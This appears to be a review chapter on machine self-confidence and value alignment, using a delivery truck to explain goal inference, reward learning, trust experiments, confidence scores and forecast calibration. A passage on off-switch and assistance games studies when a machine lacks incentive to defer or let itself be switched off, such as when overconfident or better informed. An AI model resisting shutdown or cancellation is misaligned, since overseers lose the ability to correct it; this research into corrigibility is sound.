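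Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, remove the need for the user's exact map by working with a set of possible ones. Their example is a tourist who asks for a route to a museum and expects to walk past certain landmarks, unaware that the city has a metro. Users see no need to mention places that seem unavoidable, so the method looks for bottlenecks, which are places that every route passes on at least one of the possible maps. It first asks about any bottleneck that the system cannot reach, because if the user wants to pass even one of these, no plan will work. On grids of 64 squares, the method needed about 3 questions, compared with about 12 when asking about every bottleneck. The exception was the layout of connected rooms, where both approaches needed about 3. Preparing the questions on these grids took more than five minutes,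 and Tulli and colleagues have not yet tested the method with people.

### Coverage and correctness

With both methods, the software can ask only about places already in its model. Israelsen and colleagues therefore separate two checks on how well a system has understood its task: coverage, which is whether the model represents everything relevant to the task, and correctness, which is whether it ranks outcomes as the user would. They treat understanding of the task as one of five factors in a system's confidence, and the next section covers others.

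Suppose cobbled streets ruin cream doughnuts. If the truck's model leaves out road surface, coverage has failed, and no change to the rewards can make the truck choose smooth roads. If the model includes road surface but gives it too little weight, correctness has failed, and the designer can fix it by changing the weight.

A designer can test correctness by comparing the software's ranking of several runs with the user's. Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique that currently measures coverage. What counts as relevant depends on the user's goals, so a direct test would need a list of what matters that is more complete than the model itself. A model's size doesn't indicate its coverage, because infinitely many models can describe the same task equally well, and a sound measure would have to give them all the same score. For example, a map of junctions and a map of road segments may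 hold the same information in different numbers of states. Checking every assumption behind the model separately could take more computation than planning the route. Israelsen and colleagues speculate that language models could help by questioning users about their goals.

Unexplained choices can still be a warning. If a dispatcher keeps cancelling runs that the software rates highly, and no setting of the weights accounts for the pattern, the model may well be missing something the dispatcher cares about. The dispatcher may also be inconsistent, so the pattern is a good reason to ask about the cancellations but doesn't establish that the model is incomplete.

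### Learning priorities from choices

Planning software works out what to do from a given reward, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward that would explain observed behaviour. The Bayesian version assigns a probability to each of several candidate rewards and updates the probabilities whenever the user makes a choice.

The two routes from the previous section show how this works. Suppose the software has two candidate values for $w$, the number of minutes of delay that the dispatcher considers as bad as a capture. A value of 100 favours the quicker route A (equivalent to 30 minutes of delay, against 37 for B), and a value of 300 favours the safer route B (41 minutes, against 50 for A).

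The software also needs a model of how people choose. A common one assumes that people usually pick the better option but sometimes don't, and that mistakes become rarer as the difference grows:

$$P(B \mid w) = \frac{e^{-\kappa C_B}}{e^{-\kappa C_A} + e^{-\kappa C_B}}$$

Here $C_A$ and $C_B$ are the costs of the routes at that value of $w$, and $\kappa$ is how reliably the person picks the lower-cost route. At $\kappa = 0$ the choice is random. After the dispatcher picks route B, the software multiplies each starting probability by $P(B \mid w)$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. The starting probabilities below and $\kappa = 0.2$ are invented for illustration.

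| Candidate $w$ | Probability before | Chance of choosing B | Product | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.35 |
| 300 minutes | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.65 |

The average value of $w$ rises from 160 to 230 minutes. Route B is better whenever $w$ exceeds 187.5, so this one choice changes the software's top-ranked route from A to B.

The inferred objective can be wrong if the software is mistaken about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, flashy packet of peanuts without noticing a cheaper and larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Similarly, if the dispatcher's screen left out a third route that was faster than B and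 just as safe, software that assumed the dispatcher had seen it would conclude that the dispatcher prefers slower routes.

In simulations, Freedman and colleagues measured how much reward a robot lost by misjudging which options a person had. The average loss was about 2.1 when the robot both wrongly assumed the person could have chosen the best option and overlooked some options the person did have. It was 0.2 or less when only one of these conditions held. A few extreme cases account for much of the difference. In the worst of them, the person's choice was the poorest option the robot considered, so the robot learned the opposite of what the person wanted. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming that people had many options, which makes this outcome less likely.

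### Experiments with a robot that adopts the user's priorities

In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bhat, Lyons, Shi and Yang (2023) tested whether it helps for a robot to adopt its user's priorities once it has learned them. Participants played a soldier searching 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen. At each site, a drone reported the probability of a threat, and an intelligent agent (the "robot") recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Sending the vehicle took about 15 seconds, but a soldier who went in without it lost 5 points of health if there was a threat. The participant made the decision, then rated their trust in the recommendations on a slider.

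The robot used one of three strategies:

- The non-learner assumed that the person had the same priorities as the robot.
- The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's priorities and used them to predict trust and behaviour, but still based its recommendations on its own.
- The adaptive learner estimated the person's priorities and adopted them.

Each participant completed one mission with each strategy, in an order that varied between participants. The robot learned by Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, with one change to the model of choice. It assumed that people follow a recommendation outright with a probability equal to their trust, and otherwise choose for themselves. Agreement from a trusting user is therefore weak evidence of what the user wants, and the robot learns mainly when the user overrules it. In the truck example, if the dispatcher's trust is 0.8 and the dispatcher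 accepts a recommendation of route B, the probability of $w = 300$ rises only from 0.30 to 0.33. If the software recommends A and the dispatcher takes B anyway, the probability rises to 0.65, as before.

The experiments differed in the robot's starting beliefs. In Experiment 1 (30 participants), the robot had a good prior, which was an estimate of people's typical priorities based on earlier data from the same task. In Experiment 2 (24 participants), it treated every balance between health and time as equally likely. All participants were University of Michigan students.

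Bhat and Shi report no standardized effect sizes, so the partial eta squared values below are calculated from their test statistics. Partial eta squared is roughly the share of variation that the strategy explains after stable differences between participants are removed, and researchers often call values above 0.14 large. The other columns give means, with standard deviations in brackets.

Experiment 2, without a good prior:

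| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–100) | 42 (20) | 45 (22) | 65 (20) | 0.38 |
| Trust after the last site (0–100) | 33 (30) | 35 (29) | 64 (30) | 0.36 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 34.5 (19.8) | 35.0 (17.4) | 60.6 (23.7) | 0.41 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 28.2 (5.5) | 28.7 (4.7) | 35.6 (2.9) | 0.53 |
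| Intention to rely (7-point scale) | 2.2 (1.2) | 2.4 (1.2) | 3.6 (1.3) | 0.37 |
| Workload | 38.2 (13.8) | 39.8 (14.9) | 31.1 (10.6) | 0.32 |
| Team performance | 45.9 (16.2) | 49.1 (14.3) | 51.6 (18.7) | No test statistic given |

Adopting the person's priorities had large effects on trust, agreement and the intention to rely. Participants also felt that they performed better and were less frustrated with the adaptive learner (partial eta squared of 0.19 for each). Their actual performance, which combined their remaining health and time according to their stated priorities, did not differ significantly. The workload value assumes that the printed statistic, 10872, is missing a decimal point.

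Experiment 1, with a good prior:

| Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner | Partial eta squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (0–100) | 73 (16) | 71 (20) | 72 (14) | 0.01 |
| Trust after the last site (0–100) | 81 (18) | 76 (21) | 76 (16) | 0.04 |
| Trust questionnaire (0–100) | 74.2 (14.8) | 71.1 (23.2) | 68.3 (17.4) | 0.05 |
| Recommendations followed, out of 40 | 36.0 (3.7) | 35.3 (4.7) | 36.0 (2.6) | 0.03 |
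| Intention to rely (7-point scale) | 4.3 (1.0) | 4.1 (1.4) | 3.7 (1.3) | No test statistic given |
| Workload | 36.9 (18.0) | 34.5 (17.0) | 39.0 (16.9) | 0.08 |
| Team performance | 61.5 (18.1) | 60.3 (17.0) | 55.8 (20.4) | 0.07 |

When the robot started with a good prior, adapting brought no apparent benefit. The only significant difference was that participants intended to rely less on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner. Bhat and Shi suggest that even small adjustments made the robot less predictable.

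The contrast between the experiments depends heavily on the robots that did not adapt. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023) explain in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, an early report on 12 participants, that without a good prior these robots took their fixed priorities from the uniform starting belief. On average, that belief gives health and time equal weight, while most people care more about health. The adaptive learner in Experiment 2 was therefore compared with robots whose settings suited few participants. The non-learner in Experiment 1 received slightly more trust than the adaptive learner in Experiment 2. This comparison is rough because the participants were different, but it suggests that a dispatch company could gain much of the benefit of adapting by setting sensible defaults from past dispatchers' choices. That would be harder with users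 who differ more than students at one university do.

A plausible explanation for the lack of improvement in performance is that the drone's report usually gave participants enough information to decide for themselves, as Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2024) point out in *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, a chapter about the same 24 people as Experiment 2. Participants acted much the same with every strategy, and the adaptive learner recommended what they would have done anyway. The adaptive learner may still have improved performance modestly. Its average was 5.7 points above the non-learner's, about a third of a standard deviation, and a study of 24 people could easily miss a difference of that size.

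### When to follow the user's priorities and when to question them

In Experiment 2, people trusted the adaptive learner more because it agreed with them, although there is no clear evidence that it improved their results. If a dispatcher picks route A because of an outdated report about the gang, software that treats the choice as a preference will learn to recommend risky routes, and the dispatcher may trust it more for doing so. The system should accept the user's trade-off between delay and theft, but ask when a choice may rest on a mistaken fact or contradicts what the user has said.

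In the chapter's simulations, mismatched priorities reduced trust mainly when threats were common, and a mismatched robot could keep the simulated person's trust when threats were rare. Trust could also be low when the robot and the person were both extremely cautious, because the robot planned for the average outcome while the person judged each site by what happened there. If a site turned out to be empty, the person saw sending in the armoured vehicle as a waste of time. Bhat and colleagues conclude that completely matching priorities may not always be best and suggest looking for a middle ground.

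Assistance games offer a more general argument for asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 as a model in which a person and a machine both pursue what the person wants, but only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from the person's behaviour. In a related model, the off-switch game, the machine can act at once, switch itself off or wait for the person to decide. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) restates the main result, that a machine serving a rational and fully informed person never has an incentive to disable the off switch. If the person stops an action, the machine learns that the action was unwanted.

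A hypothetical launch decision shows where the incentive comes from. A launch is worth 10 points if it fits the dispatcher's priorities and −20 if it doesn't, and a cancelled launch is worth 0. The software can launch at once or wait for the dispatcher to decide, but the dispatcher may approve an unwanted launch or cancel a wanted one.

| Software's probability that the launch is wanted | Average for launching at once | Average for waiting, if the dispatcher makes no errors | Dispatcher's error rate above which waiting is worse |
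|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Waiting is worthwhile at 70 per cent even if the dispatcher is wrong almost half the time, but at 99 per cent it is worthwhile only if the dispatcher is almost never wrong.

Solving an assistance game exactly is usually impractical because the machine has to plan for everything it might learn. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games in which one step is enough if the person acts to reveal the goal and the robot interprets the action accordingly. They show this on a simple block-building task. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the framework to conversational assistants that must decide when a clarifying question is worth asking. Its tests deliberately give the assistant a model of the user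 that differs from the simulated user, which is closer to real conditions.

The main objection is that a machine's incentive to ask depends on its uncertainty, and a machine can be certain and wrong. If the user's real priorities are not among the candidates the software considers, observing more of the user's choices may still make it confident in a wrong candidate, and it will then stop asking when it most needs to. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) notes that a robot has less incentive to defer when it is too certain of what the person wants and considers the person irrational. Simulations by Milli and colleagues, which Bhat and Shi describe, show why a designer might accept less deference. When people did not choose rationally, robots served them better by acting on an estimate of their preferences than by obeying every order, though this advantage depends on the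 estimate being good.

Unequal information causes a similar difficulty. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* shows that a rational machine always defers to a better-informed person and never to a less-informed one, and that simple attempts to encourage deference can backfire. A truck that sees everything the dispatcher sees, plus sensor readings the dispatcher doesn't, would have no incentive to wait for approval. If its model is sound, launching at once may serve the dispatcher well, but a truck with a faulty model would also launch without waiting. A designer who wants cancellation to work in both cases should make it a hard limit that does not depend on the software's estimate of what the dispatcher wants.

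## Computing the system's confidence before a task

Even with the right objective, a truck will sometimes face a run it should not attempt. System confidence is the software's estimate of how well the run will go relative to the acceptance threshold, $z^*$. Here, the software makes this estimate before the truck leaves.

### From hand-assigned values to five factors

The idea of a machine reporting its own "self-confidence" goes back to Hutchins and colleagues (2015), who wanted to alert users to gaps in an unmanned vehicle's abilities. Human experts judged where those abilities might break down and encoded their judgements by hand, according to *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2018). This gives the user access to expert knowledge, but *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed,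 2022) points out that the experts have to assign a value to every scenario the vehicle could meet. A company with trucks in ten cities, four kinds of weather, three levels of sensor coverage and five kinds of cargo would need 600 values, and each new city would add 60.

Factorized Machine Self-Confidence replaces the experts' values with ones the software computes from material it already uses for planning. Aitken and colleagues proposed its five factors in 2016, and Israelsen and colleagues described the full framework in 2025.

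| Factor | Question | What would lower it on the delivery run | Working version by 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment with user intent | Has the system understood what the user wants? | The dispatcher has just changed the priorities in a loosely worded order | None |
| Model validity | Does the system's model match the real world closely enough? | The gang keeps making moves that the model rates as very unlikely | Partial |
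| Solver quality | Does the planner find good enough plans for this task? | The map is too large for the truck's computer to search properly | Yes |
| Expected outcome | Are the likely results good enough for the user? | The customer moves the deadline forward | Yes |
| Past experience | What do earlier runs by this system or similar ones suggest? | The truck did badly on the same roads last month | None |

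The two factors that have been fully implemented are the easiest to quantify. Once the software has a model of the task, it can simulate its plan and count the results. The other factors concern the model itself, which depends on what the designer knew and what the user wanted. Existing checks of user intent can test a model's correctness but not its coverage. Established statistical tests can check a model's validity by comparing its probabilities with recorded runs, but a truck in a new city has no recorded runs. The next section covers a version of the validity factor that robots have used during operation.

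Past experience could provide information that no model contains. Suppose fuel becomes expensive, and the gang stops chasing trucks and instead waits in ambush at junctions that are hard to escape. The truck's model doesn't include ambushes, but another company's trucks may already have met them. To use their experience, the software would need to work out how far it applies to its own truck's run.

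Israelsen and colleagues suggest listing the factors or summarizing them by the lowest score. An average can mislead because a serious weakness in one factor can ruin a run however good the others are. If four factors score 1 on a common scale from −1 to 1 and the fifth scores −1, the average is a reassuring 0.6, even though the truck may be about to pursue the wrong objective.

### Comparing simulated results with the threshold

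The expected-outcome factor, which Israelsen and colleagues also call outcome assessment, takes the truck's plan as given and measures how its results compare with the user's standard. The calculation has four steps:

1. Simulate the run many times under the chosen policy and record the result, $z$, of each run.
2. Find how far each result exceeds $z^*$, counting results below $z^*$ as zero, and average over all the runs. This is the upper partial moment, or UPM.
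3. Find how far each result falls short of $z^*$, counting results above $z^*$ as zero, and average over all the runs. This is the lower partial moment, or LPM.
4. Divide UPM by LPM and convert the ratio to a scale from −1 to 1.

In symbols,

$$\text{UPM} = \mathbb{E}[\max(z - z^*, 0)], \qquad \text{LPM} = \mathbb{E}[\max(z^* - z, 0)]$$

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{\text{UPM}/\text{LPM} - 1}{\text{UPM}/\text{LPM} + 1} = \frac{\text{UPM} - \text{LPM}}{\text{UPM} + \text{LPM}}$$

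Converting the ratio to a score between −1 and 1 makes it easier to read, because the ratio runs from zero to infinity. A score of 1 means no simulated run fell short of the threshold, −1 means none exceeded it, and 0 means the excesses and shortfalls balance.

Suppose a system scores 25 in half its runs and −5 in the other half. The table shows its confidence at three thresholds.

| Threshold, $z^*$ | UPM | LPM | Confidence |
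|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 10 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 | −2/3 |

The system, the task and the plan are the same in every row, so the change in the user's standard is what moves the confidence from fairly high to fairly low. A system therefore cannot report this kind of confidence until somebody chooses a threshold, and two users with different standards should see different numbers for the same truck.

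The score is not a probability of success. In the first row it is 2/3, but only half the runs meet the threshold. The score also depends on a setting that controls how steeply the scale rises, and the table uses the simplest value, 1. A value of 2 would square UPM and LPM before combining them, which would raise the 2/3 to 0.92 without any change in the system.

Israelsen and colleagues borrowed partial moments from finance, where analysts use them to compare investments with a target return. They also considered prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge uncertain outcomes. In this theory, people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point, tend to give losses more weight, and exaggerate the chance of extreme outcomes. Partial moments also use a reference point but omit the personal weights, which are difficult to determine for each user.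 A dispatcher who especially dreads thefts will therefore find the basic score too optimistic unless the results already reflect that dread.

The confidence score distinguishes between policies that a planner ranks equally. The steady policy always yields 100, while the risky one yields 800 with probability 0.65 and −1,200 otherwise, so both average 100. At $z^* = 0$, the steady policy's confidence is 1 and the risky policy's is 0.11. At $z^* = 200$, which requires arrival within eight steps, the steady policy's confidence falls to −1 and the risky policy's only to −0.11.

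Both scores changed sign together because UPM minus LPM always equals the average result minus the threshold $z^*$. The score is therefore positive exactly when the average is above the threshold. Although the method was meant to improve on averages, the spread of the results affects only the size of the score.

Israelsen and colleagues computed the score for the delivery truck on three maps, with 1,000 simulated runs on each and $z^* = 0$. On the hardest map, the truck could not avoid capture and the score was −1. The score was higher on a map that gave the truck some chance of escape but few ways to the customer, and much higher on one with several escape routes. The planner had found the best policy in every case, so the differences came from the maps and starting positions. A low score caused by these conditions is a reason to cancel the run or wait for the gang to move.

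The usefulness of a confidence score also depends on which result is simulated. A truck that evades the gang for an hour before delivering gets a poor total reward, so a score based on that total mostly measures the truck's ability to deliver quickly. It would mislead a dispatcher who cares more about keeping the cargo than about speed.

### When very different systems get the same score

The formula's main weakness is that a large, rare result can balance a small, common one. Suppose a reliable system scores +10 with probability 0.9 and −45 with probability 0.1, while a long-shot system scores +90 with probability 0.1 and −5 with probability 0.9. At $z^* = 0$, both have a UPM of 9 and an LPM of 4.5, so both have a confidence of 1/3, even though the reliable system succeeds nine times as often.

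A dispatcher could reasonably want either system, depending on how serious a failure would be, but a score of 1/3 would not help them choose. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge this problem and discuss several extensions that reduce it. The simplest is to report the odds of success, which are the probability of meeting the threshold divided by the probability of missing it. The odds are 9 to 1 for the reliable system and 1 to 9 for the long shot. Odds ignore how far a result falls from the threshold, so they complement the score but cannot replace it.

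The software can also repeat the calculation at several thresholds:

| Threshold | Reliable system: confidence | Reliable system: chance of success | Long-shot system: confidence | Long-shot system: chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | 0.67 | 90% | 1 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.33 | 90% | 0.33 | 10% |
| 20 | −1 | 0% | −0.53 | 10% |

The extra thresholds show that the long shot never does very badly and the reliable system never does very well. But the long shot looks at least as good as the reliable system in every confidence column, so the dispatcher should also see the chances of success.

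Another suggestion, squaring the excesses and shortfalls before averaging them, separates the two systems in a misleading way. At $z^* = 0$, the reliable system scores −0.38 and the long shot scores 0.95, so a dispatcher would see near-total confidence in a truck that fails nine times in ten. This happens because squaring makes the rare +90 count for far more than the frequent small losses.

A report can instead list outcomes separately. The dispatcher might see a 90 per cent chance that the doughnuts arrive and a 55 per cent chance that they arrive within an hour. This avoids a hidden weighting of theft against delay, but gives the dispatcher more to read.

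A user who wants one number for several outcomes can rank combinations of them from worst to best. In *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system*, Conlon, Acharya and colleagues (2025) used an uncrewed aircraft with learned control software to test a version of outcome assessment designed for user-specified outcomes. They found that the scores reflected changes in the aircraft's ability to achieve critical parts of its mission.

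For the truck, the ranks might be 1 for stolen, 2 for late, 3 for on time and 4 for early, with 3 as the threshold. Each outcome below the threshold is weighted by the number of ranks it falls short. Each outcome at or above the threshold is weighted by the number of ranks above it plus one, so that an on-time delivery doesn't get a weight of zero. If the chances for ranks 1 to 4 are 10, 20, 40 and 30 per cent, the upper part is 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0 and the lower part is 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4. The confidence is (1.0 − 0.4)/(1.0 + 0.4) = 0.43. Because the ranks are equally spaced, a theft counts as only twice as bad as a late delivery, so the ranking still implies an exchange rate between them.

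### Judging the planner

A poor forecast can result from a hard task or a poor plan. Solver quality, the other factor with a full working version, is meant to identify a poor plan. Ideally, the software would compare its plan with the best possible one, but the truck uses an approximate plan because it can't compute the best one. Israelsen and colleagues therefore compare the truck's planner with a trusted solver, a planner with more time or computing power that the designer has reason to rely on.

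Before the truck goes into service, the designer runs the trusted solver on many training maps, simulates its plans and trains a prediction model to estimate its results from features of the task, such as the number of junctions. Israelsen and colleagues used 341 randomly generated road networks and trained one neural network to predict the average result and another to predict the spread. Before a new run, the truck simulates its own planner's results and compares them with the prediction, without having to run the trusted solver.

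The comparison considers which planner has the higher average score, how much their results overlap, and how large the difference is relative to the range of results in the training data. Including the range keeps trivial differences from looking important. If one planner always scores about 1 point and the other about 2, their results barely overlap, but the difference hardly matters when scores in the training data range from −1,000 to 1,000. The final score runs from 0 to 2, where 1 means that the truck's planner is as good as the trusted solver and lower values mean that it is worse. A score above 1 is a reason to doubt the trusted solver, because a planner that uses less computation has outperformed it.

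In the delivery experiments, the truck planned with Monte Carlo tree search, which picks each move by simulating many possible futures. The search depth is the number of moves the planner looks ahead. On a network with 13 junctions, the trusted solver had a depth of 9. Planners with depths of 6 to 10 did about as well, and those with depths of 1 to 3 did much worse. On a network with 45 junctions, the trusted solver had a depth of 25, and only planners with depths of 22 and 28 came close to its performance. Those with depths of 7 and 10 did badly, even though they ran 1,000 simulations per move, compared with 100 on the smaller network.

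Israelsen and colleagues conclude that a depth of 9, which was adequate for the small network, would fail on the large one. They did not test a depth of 9 on the large network, but the failures there at lower and higher depths make the conclusion convincing.

Looking further ahead did not always help. On the large network, a planner that looked only one move ahead scored 0.83, better than planners with depths of 4 to 19. Israelsen and colleagues suggest that the deeper planners detected enough danger to make the truck wait, and it lost points while waiting. A designer therefore has to check a planner's results on maps of the relevant size, rather than judge it by search depth alone.

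Those comparisons ran both planners directly, without the prediction model. Israelsen and colleagues tested the prediction model separately on the 13-junction network, with a trusted solver of depth 8. They varied how often the truck reached the junction it was aiming for. A depth-1 planner was moderately worse than the trusted solver when the truck reached that junction 25 per cent of the time, and much worse at 75 per cent. This is plausible because planning ahead helps more when the truck goes where the plan sends it. But a few settings on one small network can't show how accurate the predictions would be in an unfamiliar city.

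The method also models each planner's results as a bell curve with a given average and spread, although delivery results tend to form two clusters. It could therefore fail to distinguish between two planners that lose the cargo at different rates.

Solver quality is most useful alongside outcome assessment. In another simulation, Israelsen and colleagues had the truck drive the easiest of the three maps with an unfinished policy, because the planner had not had time to settle on a solution. Every simulated run scored below zero, so the confidence was −1. The forecast was correct for that policy, but a dispatcher who saw only the −1 might have concluded that the roads were too dangerous, when a little more computing time would have solved the problem. A low solver-quality score would have shown that the problem was with the planner.

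### Checking design assumptions one by one

Neither of these calculations questions the model of the task. If three roadside sensors are dead and the model assumes that they work, the simulated truck will go on receiving their readings. Cao, Gautam and colleagues (2023), in *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, start with the assumptions instead. Their method compares a robot's situation with the conditions that its designers took for granted:

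1. The designer lists the assumptions built into the software and writes an alignment checker for each. For the truck, these might test whether every sensor has reported in the last minute and whether the wheels respond as expected.
2. The designer adds progress checkers, such as average speed or the share of the route covered, to catch problems that the list has missed.
3. The robot completes many training runs, some with deliberate faults. The software records what the checkers found and how long each run took compared with the plan.
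4. For a new run, the software finds the moments in the training runs when the checkers gave the most similar results, and uses them to adjust the planned time.

Suppose the plan allows 40 minutes for a delivery with a 60-minute limit. The four closest matches come from runs that took 1.0, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 times as long as planned, so at those rates this delivery would take 40, 48, 56 or 72 minutes. Closer matches count for more, so their weights might be 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent. Only the last match misses the limit, so the estimated chance of arriving in time is 90 per cent.

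Cao and colleagues tried the method on a simulated robot that had to get through a maze to its charger, a simulated robot on a grid, and a real robot arm that arranged nine blocks on a table. In the maze task, they varied the quality of the camera image and the behaviour of the wheels. They trained the method on 82 runs in two mazes and tested it on 82 runs in two others. Runs with more broken assumptions per second took longer, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 across the four mazes.

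In all three tasks, the forecasts separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allowed time. They did this much earlier in the maze and block tasks, where an overhead camera showed the robot the whole scene. Most of this early accuracy came from the alignment checkers. This matters for a decision before launch, because the software can already test its sensors and map in the depot, while progress checkers have nothing to measure until the truck moves.

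The method takes a lot of work. The maze robot needed about 1,100 lines of code for mapping, planning and control, and more than 2,700 for self-assessment. Israelsen and colleagues object that a sophisticated system may rest on too many assumptions to list, and that checking them all could take more computation than making the decisions. A broken assumption also doesn't always cause failure. If the gang's motorcycles break down, for example, the truck may get through.

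The maze results weaken the objection about effort. Broken assumptions tended to occur together, so a small set of checks, all on the sensors, distinguished successes from failures well. But someone still had to work out which checks to keep, and a set that suits a robot with an overhead camera may not suit a truck.

A more serious limitation is that the method relies on its training runs to learn how a broken assumption affects the chance of success. When Cao and colleagues damaged a robot's wheels more severely than in any of those runs, the checkers detected the fault, but the software kept predicting success for a long time because its training included no example of a robot that could only drive in circles.

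Assumption checks and simulated outcomes are best used together. A check can find the dead sensors that the simulation ignores. A simulation would show that a run is hopeless even though every assumption holds, as may happen when the gang is waiting outside the customer's door.

### Testing stated probabilities

When a truck's software forecasts the chance that each run will succeed, the company can compare the forecasts with the outcomes to test two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Forecasts are calibrated if the stated probabilities match the frequency of success, so that about 80 in every 100 runs with an 80 per cent forecast succeed. They discriminate well if successful runs had higher forecasts than failed ones.

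A system can be perfectly calibrated and have no discrimination. Suppose a company sends 100 trucks regardless of the forecasts, and 80 arrive. The table compares three sets of forecasts the software might have given.

| Forecasts | Calibrated? | Discrimination | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% for every run | Yes | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 95% for 80 runs, of which 76 succeed; 20% for the other 20, of which 4 succeed | Yes | 0.88 | 0.07 |
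| 60% for the 80 runs that succeed; 50% for the 20 that fail | No | 1.00 | 0.18 |

The discrimination column gives the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. This is the area under the ROC curve, which Cao and colleagues used as their main measure. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column is the Brier score, which Israelsen and colleagues recommend for checking forecasts. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with a success counted as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better, and poor calibration and poor discrimination both raise the score.

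The system that always forecasts 80 per cent could help the company estimate its yearly losses, but it can't help the dispatcher choose which runs to cancel. Suppose that an arrival is worth 600 points, a theft −1,300 and a cancelled run 0. Sending a truck is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 68 per cent. With a forecast of 80 per cent every time, the dispatcher sends all 100 trucks and gains 22,000 points. If the system instead forecasts 95 per cent for 80 of the trucks and 20 per cent for the other 20, the dispatcher sends only the 80 and gains 40,400 points.

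The forecasts of 60 and 50 per cent are both below the cutoff, so a dispatcher who took them literally would cancel everything and gain nothing. But past records would show that runs with a forecast of 60 per cent always succeed, and a dispatcher who knew this could send exactly the right trucks and gain 48,000 points. No correction to a constant forecast of 80 per cent could identify the 20 trucks that will be lost. Poor calibration is therefore often easier to repair than poor discrimination, provided conditions stay the same.

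These tests require many runs. If the software forecasts 80 per cent for 50 runs, anywhere from 35 to 45 successes would be unsurprising, so the company could not distinguish a true rate of 80 per cent from one of 75 or 85. Cancelled runs have no result, so if the dispatcher cancels every run with a low forecast, nobody learns whether those forecasts were right. To find out, the company could let some of those runs go ahead with cheap cargo, or rely on simulation.

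A truck can also forecast its chance of success accurately and still perform badly. One that forecasts a 5 per cent chance of success and succeeds 5 per cent of the time has a Brier score of about 0.05, better than any in the table, but is too unreliable for deliveries. The confidence score from −1 to 1 isn't a probability, so its calibration can't be checked directly. Software that reports the score should also report the chance of meeting $z^*$, which the company can test against results.

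### Errors the simulations inherit

A simulated forecast can be no better than the model behind it. Suppose the truck's model assumes the gang can travel one junction per step, but the gang has bought faster motorcycles. The software simulates 10,000 runs and forecasts a 90 per cent chance of success, while the true chance is 60 per cent. With that many runs, the typical sampling error is only about 0.3 percentage points. Another 10,000 runs would reduce the sampling error but not the 30-point gap caused by the wrong assumption.

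The solver-quality score would not reveal the mistake either, because both planners are judged on the same slow gang. A calibration test could also miss it if the company compares the forecasts with runs simulated using the truck's own model. The forecasts will look almost perfectly calibrated because the simulated results contain the same error. A proper test needs real deliveries or an independently built simulator.

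Israelsen and colleagues compare the danger with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill at something overestimate their ability. Their framework offers some protection, because the threshold comes from outside the system and doubts about the model should reduce the weight a user gives to the forecast. But the other factors still depend largely on the software's own model of the task, and Israelsen and colleagues accept that a system can at best detect what its designers built it to look for. Their methods also assume that the truck perceives its surroundings correctly. The calculations are much harder to apply to software that learned to act by trial and error without learning a model of the world, because it cannot simulate what would happen next.

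A designer can at least test how much a forecast depends on a doubtful assumption. In 2016 work described by Israelsen and colleagues, Sweet and colleagues based a system's confidence on its chance of success and on how sensitive that chance is to uncertain data. The truck's software, for example, could repeat its simulations with a faster gang. If the chance of success fell from 90 to 60 per cent, the dispatcher should see both figures and might ask for a recent sighting before sending the truck. This works only for assumptions that somebody has thought to vary, so a designer who never considered that the gang might buy new motorcycles would not have run the second simulation.

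## Updating confidence while the task is under way

A confidence estimate made at the depot is based on the information the software had when the truck left. Twenty minutes later, a road may have closed or the gang may have appeared somewhere unexpected. A dispatcher with a radio link could still call the truck back, but the original estimate is a poor basis for that decision.

Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, use a quick check to decide when a small wheeled robot should rerun the simulations behind its confidence estimate. Each rerun simulated the rest of the route ten times in a detailed simulator and took 46 seconds on average. The robot was meant to reach its goal within 60 seconds of driving, so rerunning the simulations every second would have taken about 46 minutes of computing. The quick check, which compared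 the robot's position with its predicted position, took only 0.003 seconds.

### The event-triggered algorithm

On the delivery run, the algorithm would work as follows:

1. Before departure, the software simulates the run many times. It stores the predicted states for each moment, computes its confidence from the same simulations and reports it to the dispatcher.
2. At each time step on the road, it observes the actual state and looks up the prediction for that moment.
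3. It computes how surprising the observation is for each quantity the designer has chosen to monitor, and keeps the most surprising result.
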